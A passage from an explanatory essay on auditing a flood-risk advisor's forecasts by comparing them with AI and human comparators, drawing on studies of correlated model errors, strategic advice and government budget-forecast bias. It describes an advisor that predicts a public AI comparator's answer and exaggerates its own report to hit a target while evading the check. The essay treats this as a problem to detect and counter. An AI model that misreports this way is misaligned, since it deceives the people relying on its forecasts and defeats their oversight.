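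The city could also look for dissimilar models before asking them about the river. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used an ordinary text compressor to compare 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. Two models' responses share patterns if they compress much better together than separately. The method then adjusts for the responses' length and mix of characters. On ten unrelated benchmarks, less similar pairs shared fewer wrong answers, even after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning. The link was modest (average correlation −0.22). Groups of five models chosen for dissimilarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The benchmarks had fixed answers, so the method still needs to be tested on forecasts.

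### Disagreement caused by private information

Suppose the advisor can read an upstream gauge and the comparator can't. The comparator forecasts 0.5 every evening, while the advisor gives 0.7 on half of the evenings and 0.3 on the rest, as the gauge readings justify. On any one evening, the city can't tell whether the gap between the forecasts comes from the gauge or from bias. Over many evenings, the average gap is zero if the comparator is well calibrated, because an honest advisor's extra information raises and lowers its forecast by equal amounts on average.

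For this test, the city should choose evenings by the comparator's forecast, such as all evenings on which that forecast was between 0.45 and 0.65. If it examines only evenings on which the advisor reported at least 0.6, it will find the advisor 20 points above the comparator every time and wrongly conclude that the advisor is biased.

Some private information stays relevant for months. If the advisor knows that the reservoir is full this winter and the comparator does not, the advisor's forecasts will be higher than the comparator's every evening until spring. Comparing with Saturdays helps because a full reservoir raises the risk on Saturdays too.

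### When the advisor expects a second opinion

An advisor that can predict the comparator's forecast can adjust its own to offset it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision maker who sometimes asks a personal AI for a second opinion and takes a weighted average of the two answers. The advisor wants the final estimate to match a target. It knows what the personal AI will say, but not whether the decision maker will ask.

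Suppose the flood advisor's target is 0.62 and the comparator will say 0.55. To keep the example simple, the city has no opinion of its own and gives both forecasts equal weight. In this case the advisor's best report is

0.62 + Δ × (0.62 − 0.55), where Δ = p / (4 − 3p)

and p is the chance that the city consults the comparator.

| Chance of consulting | Advisor's report | City's estimate if it doesn't consult | City's estimate if it does |
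|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.620 | 0.620 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.690 | – | 0.620 |

If the city always averages the advisor's report with a second forecast that the advisor can predict, the advisor gets exactly the final estimate it wants. If the city uses the second forecast only sometimes, no single report produces that estimate both with and without it. The advisor also misses its target when it can't predict the second forecast. If the city always averages the two and the unpredictable part of the second forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, the final estimate varies around the target with a standard deviation of 5 points.

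Even an advisor with no stake might exaggerate if the city averages forecasts. In the model, an advisor whose target is the truth exaggerates to correct a second opinion it considers wrong. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this in an online game in which 69 people acted as city managers and received advice that the researchers had fixed in advance. A simple version of this correction made the players' final forecasts more accurate on average. Errors remained, partly because players with both kinds of advice kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess.

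The basic model has no penalty for exaggeration, but a proper score adds one. If the city averages the flood advisor's report with that of a comparator who has the same belief, the advisor has to exaggerate twice as far to close the market. With a score weight of 100 and a stake of 1, averaging shrinks the advisor's window for misreporting from 0.50–0.60 to 0.55–0.60 and cuts the average cost to the city from $500 to $125 per evening.

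A public AI model is especially easy for the advisor to predict, because the advisor can ask it the same question. The city should therefore keep several strong comparators and choose one at random only after it receives the advisor's forecast. It can tell the advisor that it will make comparisons without saying which forecaster it will use. It should also keep the individual forecasts. In the example with certain consultation, the advisor hits its target but doubles its gap from the comparator from 7 points to 14, so the difference test would need only about a quarter as many evenings to detect it.

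The city should not reward the advisor for agreeing with the comparator. That would encourage the advisor to predict the comparator's forecast instead of the river, and to discard any information the comparator lacks. Zero-sum scoring avoids this by comparing each forecast with the outcome.

### The record of government budget forecasts

Governments have faced a similar problem for decades. A forecast of fast economic growth raises expected tax revenue, so a government can promise more spending without appearing to borrow more. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, makes its own forecasts. CBO (2023) compared its record since about 1980 with those of presidential administrations and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table gives average errors in percentage points; positive numbers mean the forecasts were too high.

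| Forecast | Administration | CBO | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real growth over two years | +0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Real growth over five years | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Three-month interest rate over five years | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

The growth forecasts lean in the direction that suits the administration. But the majority was less accurate on interest rates. The administration forecast lower rates than everyone else, and its forecasts were closer to the truth. An auditor might have suspected bias at the time, because lower rates also make a budget look better by reducing what the government pays on its debt. All three forecasters overestimated rates, and comparing their forecasts could not have revealed that. CBO also notes that their largest overestimates usually came at the same time, because they all faced the same surprises.

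Disagreement with independent forecasters can still predict error. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that official forecasts that were especially optimistic compared with private ones were more likely to prove too optimistic. From 1999 to 2007, euro-area governments avoided forecasting deficits above the European Union's limit of 3% of GDP, even when this was inaccurate, which is an example of forecasts clustering at a threshold. Private forecasters, who didn't have to meet the limit, showed no such bias.

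Independent forecasts may also reduce the bias. *Over-optimistic official forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger) reports less bias in euro countries with certain national budget rules, particularly where an independent fiscal institution provides the forecasts. Governments that already cared about accuracy may have been more likely to create such an institution, so it may not explain all of the difference.

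The bias grows with the length of the forecast. An earlier study by Frankel, quoted by the Mercatus Center, found that official forecasts of the budget balance were too favorable by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Comparing forecasts is most useful over these longer periods, because outcomes take years to arrive. For example, CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* reports that the White House budget office expected growth of about 3% a year, while CBO expected about 1.8% after 2026, close to most outside forecasts. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* reports that the White House's economic advisers forecast about 4% a year through 2028. The past record favors CBO's forecast, but it won't be clear which forecast was closest until the outcomes are known.

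### What to do when the forecasts disagree

The city should decide in advance how large a disagreement calls for action. Over 32 evenings, an average difference of more than about 3.5 points would be unlikely by chance if the nightly differences have a standard deviation of 10. For a single evening, it would be reasonable to act when the two forecasts are more than 20 points apart and on opposite sides of the threshold. Smaller gaps near the threshold matter less. If the advisor says 0.62, the comparator says 0.54 and the true probability is between them, the wrong decision costs at most $6,000. That justifies paying $8 for another AI forecast, but not hiring a panel of experts.

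When a disagreement passes the trigger, the city can go through these steps in order, stopping when it has an explanation:

1. *Recheck the evidence.* The city confirms that both forecasters had the same question, packet and deadline. It asks the advisor what else it knows, verifies the answer at its source, and gives it to the comparator for a new forecast. If the gap closes, the advisor probably had useful information.
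2. *Add a comparator.* The city asks a different kind of forecaster, such as a hydrologist if the first comparator was an AI model, without revealing the other forecasts. If the hydrologist agrees with the advisor, the first comparator may be the one that is wrong.
3. *Discount the advisor.* If both comparators disagree with the advisor in the direction of its stake, the city subtracts the part of the gap that appears only when closing is in play. With an average gap of 7 points on market evenings and 2 on Saturdays, it subtracts 5, so a report of 0.62 becomes 0.57 and the market stays open.
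4. *Exclude the advisor.* An advisor that learns about the discount can add another 5 points to its forecasts, as in the cheap-talk model. If the gap grows after the discount begins, the city should stop using the advisor for decisions in which it has a stake, and rely on the comparators.
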